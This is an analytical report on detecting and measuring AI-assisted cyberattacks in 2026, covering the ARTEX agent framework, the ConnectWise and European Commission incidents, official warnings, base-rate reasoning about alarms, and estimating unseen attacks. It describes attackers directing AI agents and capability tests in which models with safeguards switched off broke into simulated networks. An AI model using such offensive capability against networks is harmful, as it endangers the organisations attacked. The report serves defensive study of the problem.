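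The European Commission took longer to inform the public. It detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it 28 days later, after Politico had reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). A Commission spokesperson told journalists that "this was done with AI tools", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), but didn't name ARTEX. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reportedly identified ARTEX.

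The attacks in Japan are harder to place in the sequence. Greig had described ARTEX attacks on Japanese financial institutions as a national scandal by 13 November, so the public knew of them before the FBI's alert. But Greig's article doesn't include when the attacks began or who first reported them.

Nobody has published the date of the first private report either. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, dates the rise in attacks to September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents to the agency, but some may have done so weeks after the incidents happened.

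An earlier NCSC announcement suggests that the pattern was slow to emerge. On 3 November, the agency's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) noted that companies were finding far more software weaknesses, but that experts hadn't yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. These attacks could have risen without such a rise in exploitation, because many use stolen passwords rather than newly found weaknesses. But if the agency had already recognised the rise by 3 November, it is odd that its chief executive spoke of a rise in the coming months.

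Official warnings also started with one tool and widened later. The FBI's November alert was about ARTEX. The NCSC named five other frameworks, and the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift. An organisation that searched its logs only for ARTEX in November could have missed the others.

### Did the FBI change its figure?

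The FBI's first alert contained a serious overstatement about ConnectWise. The company's backup service had permission to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 environments, which Microsoft calls tenants. The alert said the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) repeated this claim on 17 November.

Two days later, JC Post, a local news site in Kansas, reprinted the alert as *FBI warning* (2026). In that version, the compromise had instead "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the same number of tenants. The surrounding text is nearly identical, so the FBI very probably softened the sentence within a week of publishing it. It doesn't seem to have announced a correction.

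The softer version agrees with Microsoft's findings. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) had already described the 2,250 as attempted sign-ins on 23 October. Kapko adds that Microsoft didn't disclose how many customers the attackers had compromised, and that a successful login doesn't necessarily mean they took any data. Reports that the attackers got into all 2,250 customers' systems are therefore wrong, or at least unsupported.

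Agencies often justify a delay by the need to check facts, which is sometimes a good reason. It was a weak reason here because the accurate description was available three weeks before the alert. The mistake greatly affected any count of victims but made little difference to a company deciding whether to secure its accounts.

A campaign against more than 200 organisations in October also had far more targets than known victims. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at only nine of them.

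### Which signal came first?

In the ARTEX case, the first public warning came from material that the attacker had left exposed, which an agency can't rely on attackers to do. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike analysed the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools and the associated infrastructure, and found personal details there that may identify the suspect.

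Victims' logs and Microsoft's telemetry probably recorded traces of ARTEX earlier. Microsoft found that the group behind the ConnectWise attack was using it as early as September. But Microsoft didn't publicly link the group to ARTEX until 21 October, and it may have worked out the September date only after investigating.

Internet scans could also have given earlier warning. The Hacker News reports counts of exposed ARTEX consoles, which imply that 831 had appeared by about 8 October, when the developer withdrew the code. Hundreds were therefore already visible around the time of CrowdStrike's report, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers and they weren't necessarily all online at once. Anyone who knew what to search for could have seen the tool spreading several weeks before Censys made its count on 5 November.

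Incident databases tend to be the slowest. The OECD's *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cyberattacks in South Korea* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 30 July, describes a 19.5% increase in cyber incidents during the first half of the year. By then, those incidents were between one and nearly seven months old. The figure also covers cyber incidents of every kind, so a bank couldn't have used it to work out how many involved AI.

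The best-documented example for each signal gives a rough comparison:

| Signal | Example | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Security company's telemetry | ConnectWise attack | 6 days from the attack |
| Honeypots | PHP2Shell attempts | 5 days from the first attempts that Amazon recorded |
| Attacker's own files | South Korean breaches | Up to about 2 weeks from the first breach |
| Internet scans | ARTEX consoles | At least 4 weeks after hundreds had appeared |
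| AI company's logs | Claude Code campaign of 2025 | About 2 months from the company's discovery |
| Incident database | South Korean incidents | 1 to 7 months from the incidents |

These are single cases with different starting points, so they don't give average speeds. The Claude Code figure is the most flattering because it counts only from when Anthropic noticed the attackers. Companies are also more likely to publicise investigations that went well, so the typical delay is probably longer than in these examples.

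The table leaves out mandatory reports because outsiders mostly can't see how quickly they arrive. European law gives many victims 24 hours to send an early warning, so a government may know about an attack weeks before the public does. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it uses that time to warn other organisations privately.

### Saving this victim, or the next thousand

A victim with less than three hours could not have relied on reporting to a government for help, because they would have had to notice the intrusion, describe it, send the report and receive useful advice while the agent kept working. Only defenses already in place can act that fast. For example, a sensor could cut off a stolen account, or an AI provider's classifier could refuse the attacker's request. The short time available also supports the FBI's advice to automate the first steps of containment.

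A slower warning can still protect organisations that the attackers haven't reached yet. The campaign against more than 200 organisations lasted 11 days. If the group had attacked them at a steady pace, it would have reached about 18 a day. A warning after three days would have come in time for roughly 145 of the 200, and a warning after seven days for about 73. The FBI's alert, published in mid-November, came too late for all of them. (The real pace was probably uneven, and a warning protects only those who act on it.)

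Defenders had a better chance of early warning in the days before the ConnectWise attack. Kapko reports that, over four days ending on 14 October, the same group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft observed more than 151,000 failed logins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The attempt failed, and the next day the group used the same infrastructure against ConnectWise's customers.

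The attack that the eight organisations' defences stopped could have given everyone else up to four days' notice that a group with AI agents was looking for a way in. A system that collects only successful break-ins would have discarded this evidence. Kapko doesn't say whether Microsoft recognised the pattern at the time. If it did, it could have blocked the infrastructure across its own services or shared the details with others before 15 October.

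An agency can also send a general warning before it has identified the threat. Buehler and colleagues describe the same approach for outbreaks, where officials can recommend precautions against any respiratory infection before a laboratory identifies the germ, and offer the right antibiotic afterwards. In October, an agency could have advised companies to restrict suppliers' access to their systems without proving that an AI was involved. It could have sent details of how to recognise ARTEX when they were ready.

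People may not see a warning until days after it is published. The FBI released its alert on a Friday, but it spread widely only the following Tuesday, after the bureau's Dallas office posted it on X. According to Stanton, that post had more than five million views. By then, Americans had been through several days of outages at Microsoft, banks and airports. Many readers connected the alert with those outages, and the FBI had to explain that it was from the previous week. Stanton found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX.

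By mid-November, the alert was too late to help the South Korean institutions, ConnectWise's customers or the European Commission, but it could still help later targets. There were likely to be many, since about nine in ten of the exposed consoles researchers had found by December first appeared after 8 October.

### What could warn before the first attack?

General predictions came before ARTEX and were broadly right. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Criminals were using ARTEX by August. On 29 July, The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (2026) described South Korean banks preparing for attacks by AI agents, about two months before the breaches began.

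These warnings may have helped officials get funding for defence, but they didn't specify a tool, a likely entry point or a date. A prediction of "months" would also have looked correct if the attacks had started in September or the following spring. The breaches in South Korea show that knowing roughly what is coming doesn't necessarily prevent it, although nobody can count the attacks that the banks' preparations may have stopped.

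Investigators sometimes find the preparations for a particular attack, as Google did when it found an exploit that criminals had apparently developed with AI. Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report* dates Google's announcement to 12 May and describes the case as the first of its kind. Finding preparations gives about the earliest warning possible, but this warning depended on Google finding one group's work in time.

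**Capability tests** measure what a model could do in an attack. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so real networks may be harder to break into.

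Such tests have a mixed record of predicting real attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. This seems like useful warning of the first known misuse of ARTEX, about four months later. But the campaign that used Claude Code was under way in September 2025, about seven months before any model passed that test. A model can help people carry out attacks well before it can pass such a test, because the tests require it to finish alone. In the Claude Code campaign, people built the framework, chose the targets and approved important steps.

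The institute's headline results also concern the most capable American models, whereas most ARTEX attackers seem to prefer cheap DeepSeek models. A test of cheap models running inside public frameworks would probably have predicted the attacks of autumn 2026 better. The December results may be more informative about 2027, if open-weight models catch up and give attackers similar abilities without a provider watching. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published at the start of December, already advises every organisation to reconsider its risks because of such progress.

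**Underground forums**, where criminals trade tools and advice, might reveal what attackers plan to do next. There is little evidence of this in the case of ARTEX. CrowdStrike started from an attacker's infrastructure and Microsoft from activity in its customers' accounts, and neither is known to have had an early tip from a forum. Criminals had no particular need to discuss where to get the tool, because anyone could download it from GitHub. Some criminals did advise each other on forums to run open-weight models privately, which fits what attackers later did with ARTEX. But forums also contain boasts, frauds and advertisements, and a few correct predictions are weak evidence of how useful forums are without a record of the predictions that failed.

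**Adoption of public hacking tools** gave the most specific early sign. ARTEX was on GitHub 68 to 98 days before CrowdStrike's report, if the FBI's July date is right. The FBI estimates that the tool collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within ten weeks. That total was of limited use as a warning, because misuse began well before the ten weeks were up. Students, researchers and professional testers also star tools, and a criminal can download a tool without starring it.

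The release was the more useful moment. In July, any agency could have installed ARTEX on an isolated network, run it against practice machines and recorded the traces it left. By August, it would have known what to look for in logs and internet scans, before it knew whether anyone would misuse the tool. It would have had to do the same for other frameworks, some of which criminals might never adopt, but testing a tool that turns out to be harmless takes a few days and doesn't require a public alarm.

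## How often would an alarm be right?

An agency that had tested ARTEX in July could have started looking for its traces in other organisations' logs in August. But ordinary users and scripts would have produced almost everything in those logs. When real cases are that rare, most alarms are false, even from a very good detector.

A detector's predictive value, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on its sensitivity, the base rate and the false-alarm rate. The base rate is the share of all events that are real cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other events that set off an alarm, or B / (B + D) in the two-by-two table.

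Suppose a company's servers handle a million sessions a day, 10 of which come from attackers' AI agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. Each day, the company gets 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are right.

If 10,000 of the million sessions came from agents, the same detector would give 9,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 90% of its alarms would be right.

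Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability, gives the general formula. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N events, the detector raises N × b × s correct alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. N cancels out of the share that are correct:

predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

At the lower base rate, perfect sensitivity would barely help the company, because it would add one correct alarm to the 9 and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise only 9 false ones a day. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in a million, more than 100 times lower than it actually is.

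| Agents per million sessions | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

### The base-rate fallacy

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the real cases are. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

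The article then describes a small network with a couple of dozen users, which produces about a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and treats every ten records as one event, so there are 2 intrusions among 100,000 events. If a detector caught both and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be right. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right even if it caught both intrusions.

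Axelsson acknowledges that the number of intrusions was a guess, and nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson compared the 1-in-100,000 target with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Detectors that searched for known attack patterns did better than those that flagged anything unusual, and some came close to the target. For AI agents, too, searching for traces of a known framework would probably produce fewer false alarms than flagging unusual speed.

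Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast. AI may have made that prediction less certain. Attackers who can try many more organisations raise the base rate, which makes each alarm more likely to be right. But companies' own AI agents add harmless sessions that look like attacks, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

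### Good results in a test, poor results in use

Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Erbacher estimated that false-alarm rates had fallen about tenfold at best, while the volume of data had grown much more.

Erbacher applies this to a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets, the small pieces in which data travels, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 an hour, so checking them all would require about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The example is extreme because it treats each packet as a separate event, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector examines whole sessions.

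Real security teams receive far fewer alarms. Erbacher cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, of which 52% were false. About half the alerts were therefore right, which is far better than 0.9%. Security companies probably achieve this partly by setting their products to ignore weaker signs, which likely reduces sensitivity.

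Published scores are also hard to compare. Erbacher found that researchers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless events that a detector flags, the share of its alarms that are false, or the share of attacks it misses. For the detector in the million-session example, those figures would be 0.1%, 99% and 10%.

Even a clearly defined score can be misleading if attacks are more common in the test than in real use. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes a language-model agent that checks an energy system's logs for attacks. In a test with 18 periods of attack and 180 harmless ones, it caught 14 of the attacks and raised 5 false alarms, so 74% of its alarms were right. If only one period in 10,000 contained an attack, about 0.3% of its alarms would be right at the same error rates.

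That may still be acceptable. The test covered 30 days, so at the same pace 10,000 periods would last about four years. Staff would check roughly 280 false alarms in that time, or one every five days. A low predictive value is most harmful when there are also many alarms, although Axelsson warns that people may learn to ignore alarms even when there are few, if most are wrong.

### Adding a second test

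To reduce false alarms, the company could run a second detector on the 1,009 sessions that the first one flagged, which would take much less work than running it on all million. If the second detector also catches 90% of the agents among them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag about 8 of the 9 agents again, along with 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. About 45% of the remaining alarms would then be right, but the company would miss about two of the ten agents instead of one.

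*Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities* (Szolovits, 1999) gives a convenient way to do this calculation. A detector's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, so it measures how much more often an alarm sounds when there is an attack than when there isn't. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

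The company starts with odds of about 1 to 100,000 that a given session comes from an agent. The first detector has a ratio of 90% / 0.1%, or 900, which raises the odds to 900 to 100,000. The second has a ratio of 90, which raises them to 81,000 to 100,000, the same 45% probability.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. If both make mistakes for the same reason, the second adds much less. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 false alarms come from its own AI maintenance agents, which the first detector flags because they work fast. The agents also quickly correct failed requests. If the second detector looks for that behavior, it will flag all 200 again, along with about 8 of the other 800 false alarms. Only about 4% of the remaining alarms would then be right, instead of 45%.

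The same applies to missed attacks, since a slow and careful agent could escape two detectors that both rely on speed. It therefore helps to choose a second test that fails for different reasons. Phoning the company to ask whether it has hired a tester could rule out a kind of false alarm that no analysis of speed would catch. A provider's log is better still, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in the victim's network. *Detecting Shadow AI* also combines different kinds of evidence, but several of its signs could share a cause. For example, a developer's settings can make harmless programs look connected to an AI model.

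An organisation can also treat an alarm from either detector as enough. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give formulas for both rules, again assuming that errors are unrelated. For two detectors with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Both must sound** | s₁ × s₂ | f₁ × f₂ |
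| **Either is enough** | s₁ + s₂ − s₁ × s₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ |

If the company ran both detectors on every session and accepted an alarm from either, it would catch 99% of agents but get about 11,000 false alarms a day.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, in which a defender waits before acting instead of responding to every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting can allow more evidence to accumulate, but it is risky for a victim whose attacker may need less than three hours. It would be more suitable for an agency counting attacks than for a hospital trying to stop one.

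### Looking where agents are common

An organisation can also raise the base rate by choosing where to look. Szolovits compares two people who use the same detector, with a likelihood ratio of 100. For a student on a slow dial-up connection, the odds against an intrusion are 10,000 to 1, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being right. For someone in a university computing department that angry hackers have just threatened to attack, the odds against are only 2 to 1, so an alarm has about a 98% chance of being right.

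Investigators of AI-enabled attacks could begin with traffic from servers that host exposed ARTEX consoles. If 100 of 1,000 sessions from those servers came from attacking agents, the company's first detector would catch 90 of them and raise about one false alarm. An agency could trust those alarms, but it would learn nothing about attackers who use other servers. On ordinary decoys, the same detector would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every agent it caught if agents were as rare there as in Palisade's count of about one per million attempts.

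A public warning can have a similar effect, because some organisations learn from it that they are more likely targets. After Microsoft described the ConnectWise attack, a ConnectWise customer had good reason to take an unusual login from its backup service more seriously than it would have a month earlier.

Szolovits was responding to a proposed alarm format that included the line "Certainty: 60", meaning the designer expected 60% of such alarms to be right. The designer can't know this without knowing where people will use the detector. Security companies could instead publish each detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and let customers combine them with their own estimates of how common attacks are.

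### What does silence prove?

Axelsson points out that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always right, no matter how poor the detector is. In the original example, the company would be right 99.999% of the time with its detector switched off.

Even if investigators find no AI-enabled attacks in a sample of intrusions, they can estimate an upper limit on how common such attacks are. Suppose they carefully examine 300 randomly chosen intrusions and find no AI in any of them. If p is the share of all intrusions that involve AI, the chance of choosing 300 without AI is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The investigators can therefore say with 95% confidence that AI is involved in no more than about 1% of intrusions. In a country with 50,000 intrusions a year, that would still allow for up to about 500 involving AI.

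The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If nothing turns up in n cases, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had caused no deaths or even no complications.

The 1% limit assumes that the examiners would recognise AI whenever it was present. If they would recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding AI in any one intrusion is p/2, and the limit doubles to 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drugs. Before accepting that a drug has caused no harm, a reviewer should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

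The 300 intrusions also have to resemble the rest. If they all came from banks, they would reveal little about schools. Vets have dealt with this problem for decades, because countries want to show that their cattle are free of a disease without testing every animal. Officials first choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and then work out how likely their tests would be to find at least one case if the disease were that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). A negative result is more convincing if they test the animals most likely to be infected. Similarly, finding no AI in 300 unusually fast intrusions would be stronger evidence than finding none in 300 ordinary ones, if AI-enabled attacks do tend to be fast.

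To reassure the public with such a result, an agency would still need the "demonstrated ability to detect" that Buehler and colleagues require in their CDC framework. It could run ARTEX in authorised tests and hide the records of 20 such intrusions among the 300 files, without telling the examiners which they were. Some of the evaluations that Watkins and colleagues reviewed similarly added simulated outbreaks to real data. If the examiners recognised 10 of the 20 intrusions, the agency would have some basis for the limit of 2%. It would still need other tests for quieter tools, because examiners who recognise ARTEX might miss those.

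The upper limit isn't an estimate of the actual share. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious limit can backfire when used in later calculations. An agency that treated 1% as the base rate in the million-session example would conclude that 90% of its alarms were right. If the actual base rate were 10 in a million, fewer than 1% would be right.

The same mathematics applies to claims that a detector raises no false alarms. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, for example, eight fair tests produced no false alarms, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 31%. To show that a detector's rate is below 9 in a million, researchers would need to run it on about 333,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

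### When is an unlikely alarm worth checking?

An alarm that is right only 1% of the time can still be worth checking if missing an attack costs much more than investigating a false alarm. In the original example, the company would waste 1,000 investigations to catch 9 agents, so checking is worthwhile if each missed agent would cost more than about 111 wasted investigations. If a missed agent costs as much as 500 investigations, ignoring the alarms would cost the equivalent of 4,500, compared with only 450 if a missed agent costs as much as 50.

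The same comparison can help an agency choose a threshold. Earlier, an invented agency examined 1,000 intrusions, 100 of them by AI agents, and had to decide how fast an intruder must work to set off an alarm. It can add up the costs of each threshold, using one false alarm as the unit:

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
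| High | 10 | 60 | 130 | 610 |
| Low | 120 | 20 | 160 | 320 |

Lowering the threshold adds 110 false alarms and catches 40 more attacks, so it is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than 2.75 (110/40) times as much harm as a false alarm.

Ulvila and Gaffney use this method on data from a 1998 test that imitated the network of a US Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. They assume that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At its best setting, one detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised about 99 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of its alarms were right. They then calculate the effect of adding an equally good detector whose errors are unrelated. Responding to an alarm from either detector would cost the least. False alarms would double to nearly 200 and only about 17% of alarms would be right, but missed intrusions would drop from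 about 12 to 3, cutting the total cost by more than two-thirds. If fewer than about one in four million sessions were intrusions, it would be better to respond only when both detectors raised an alarm.

A higher predictive value is therefore not always better, and the right alarm threshold changes with the threat. But these results depend heavily on the assumed cost of a missed attack, and Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share cost figures.

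The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond. Reading a few more lines of a log takes minutes, while disconnecting a hospital's computers could delay treatment. A mistaken public warning could send thousands of organisations looking for an attack that never happened. German and colleagues call such a mistake in public health a "pseudo-outbreak", and warn that it leads to costly investigations and needless worry. An agency could reasonably investigate alarms that are right 1% of the time but require much stronger evidence before warning the public. Similarly, a hospital that can reconnect a machine within minutes could reasonably disconnect it on weaker evidence than one that needs a day.

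These calculations treat every false alarm as equally harmful, which is probably too simple. Buehler and colleagues advise evaluators to ask whether a health department has ever failed to respond to a real event because earlier false alarms had made it complacent. If that happens, later false alarms do more harm than early ones, because they make staff more likely to dismiss the next real attack.

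## How many attacks go unseen, and when is a rising count a real rise?

Investigating alarms reveals nothing about the attacks that never set one off, so an agency has to estimate their number.

An AI-enabled attack, like a case of disease, has to pass several filters before it reaches the statistics. The shares below are invented:

| Step | Share that gets through | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-enabled attack occurs | | 1,000 |
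| The victim notices it | 60% | 600 |
| Someone investigates it closely | 50% | 300 |
| The investigator recognises the AI's part | 30% | 90 |
| Someone reports it | 40% | 36 |

The system counts 36 of the 1,000 attacks, a sensitivity of 3.6%, even though no single filter removes more than 70% of the attacks that reach it. A perfectly enforced reporting law would raise the count to 90. The other 910 attacks would still go uncounted, because nobody can report an AI's part in an attack unless they have recognised it.

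Multiplying averages like this can be misleading if the same organisations do well at every step. Suppose half of the attacks hit well-defended companies, where the four shares are 90%, 80%, 50% and 50%, and the rest hit poorly defended ones, where the shares are 30%, 20%, 10% and 30%. The averages still match the table, but about 91 attacks reach the statistics, more than the table suggests, and 90 of those are at well-defended companies. The agency might wrongly conclude that attackers rarely go after weak targets.

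### Where the 15% figure comes from

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* attributes to the Justice Department an estimate that 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. That estimate isn't about break-ins, and it covers only the last filter, whether victims report the crime. In the FBI's *2014 Internet Crime Report*, the same number is the estimated share of American fraud victims who report. The FBI's footnote leads to a US Department of Justice web page for victims of financial fraud, which lists shame and embarrassment among the reasons they stay silent. A company that hides a break-in is more likely to be worried about customers and lawsuits.

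The estimate is therefore at least 12 years old, and at some point people citing it changed "fraud" to "cybercrime". It seems about right for fraud. Police and Security News' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021) summarises a survey in which about 14% of victims had told the police.

Evidence about organisations is older still. *FBI survey finds cybercrime rising* (2006) reports that, among 2,000 organisations surveyed in four states, only 9% of those attacked in 2005 had alerted law enforcement. Many of the others thought that the attack wasn't illegal or that the police could do little. New America's *The Real Reasons Why Cybercrimes May Be Vastly Undercounted* cites an estimate by the director of the FBI's complaint centre that the centre receives reports of 10 to 12% of cybercrimes.

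These numbers support the 15% less than their closeness suggests, because they describe different crimes and kinds of victim, and none of them concerns AI. Surveys also miss attacks that victims never noticed, so the share of all break-ins reported to the police is probably lower than the surveys suggest.

### Estimating the unseen from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of all the fish. German and colleagues suggest using this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases a surveillance system misses.

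Suppose one list contains 60 AI-enabled attacks, another contains 40, and 12 attacks are on both. The first list caught 12 of the second list's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all attacks, there were 60 / 0.3 = 200 in total. For lists of n₁ and n₂ cases with m in common, the formula is:

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different attacks, which leaves 112 of the estimated 200 unseen. When the overlap is small, chance can change the estimate a lot. With 8 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150.

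The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Suppose the second list's editors copy 10 more cases from the first. Their list now has 50 cases, 22 of which match, so the estimate falls to about 136 even though there are still 200 attacks. Even without copying, the estimate will be too low if some attacks are easier for everyone to find. For example, both lists might include a noisy intrusion at a large bank but miss a quiet one at a school.

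Other errors make the estimate too high. Analysts may miss a match if the lists omit victims' names, and lists that cover different kinds of attack share too few cases. Anthropic's logs record attackers who use Claude, while the exposed ARTEX consoles mostly run Chinese models, so comparing the two would greatly exaggerate the total.

No pair of existing sources seems good enough to estimate all AI-enabled attacks. The two public incident databases both draw heavily on news stories, so they tend to find the same cases. The law-firm newsletter *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (出沼, 2025) explains that victims in Japan may have to report one attack to the privacy regulator, a ministry and the police. A victim who reports to one is probably more likely to report to the others. The police and the regulator also count different things. The police received 123 ransomware reports in the first half of 2026, according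 to the news report *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先* (春夏冬, 2026), whereas the regulator counts leaks of personal data. If the two agencies matched their ransomware cases, the estimate could still serve as a rough minimum, because victims' tendency to report to both would make it too low.

A provider's logs and victims' own reports would be a better pair, since a provider can find an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed. Analysts would have to exclude reports that victims made only after the provider warned them. Even then, the estimate would cover only attacks that used that provider's models.

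### Can a system that misses most attacks show a trend?

German and colleagues write that a system with low sensitivity can still reveal a trend, provided its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. In the invented example, doubling the attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 would double the reports from 36 to 72. But the reports would also double if attacks stayed at 1,000 and investigators learned to recognise AI in 60% of cases instead of 30%.

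German and colleagues name three common causes of such false rises: greater awareness, new diagnostic tests and changes in how a system collects data. All three occurred in the United States in November 2026. The FBI's alert raised awareness of ARTEX and gave investigators traces to look for, much as a new diagnostic test would, and CISA replaced its reporting form. Any American count that began to rise that month would be hard to interpret.

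### Britain's "marked rise"

Martin reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but without counts, outsiders can't tell whether it was from 5 to 10 or from 5 to 500.

Some of the rise must be real. ARTEX, which the NCSC considers the predominant framework, was released only in July, so attacks using it started from zero. Exposed ARTEX consoles also multiplied during the autumn, and researchers count those without relying on victims' reports.

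But more AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more attacks overall. An intruder who used to run a scanning program by hand may now let ARTEX run it. The NCSC says the tools these agents use "provide no new capability", which fits this explanation. It also says the frameworks are cheap to run at scale, which suggests the total number of attacks has risen too.

Greater attention could have made the rise look larger than it was. Before anyone had described ARTEX's traces, an investigator might have recorded its traffic as ordinary scanning. Agencies also had a new category, "agentic offensive framework", in which to put cases. Several British organisations could have reported the same campaign because they shared a compromised supplier, and some of the reports behind the November announcement may have been about older attacks.

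The NCSC could test for most of this by re-examining a sample of incidents from the spring and summer with the criteria it used in November. If it found few AI-assisted attacks among them, better recognition could not explain the rise.

It could also publish how many incidents its staff examined for signs of AI, which would serve as a denominator. Suppose they examined 100 incidents in August and found AI in 5, then examined 400 in November and found it in 20. The count would have quadrupled, but the share would still be 5%. If the staff had examined 100 incidents each time, counts of 5 and 20 would be good evidence of a change.

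### Japan's 830 reports

*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, covers reports by businesses of actual or possible personal data leaks through unauthorised access. The commission received 166 reports in April, 163 in May and 185 in June. In the first 16 days of October it received 830, about nine times the daily rate from April to June.

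The table also groups the reports by the number of people affected:

| People affected | April to June | 1–16 October | Increase in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 462 | 588 | 7 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 14 | 23 | 9 times |
| Over 1 million | 7 | 22 | 18 times |
| Unknown | 31 | 197 | 36 times |
| **All reports** | **514** | **830** | **9 times** |

More attention could explain part of this. On 7 October, the commission published a warning about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表（令和８年10月７日）* (2026). *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" by 12 October. Businesses that read the news may have searched their logs or become more careful about their legal duty to report.

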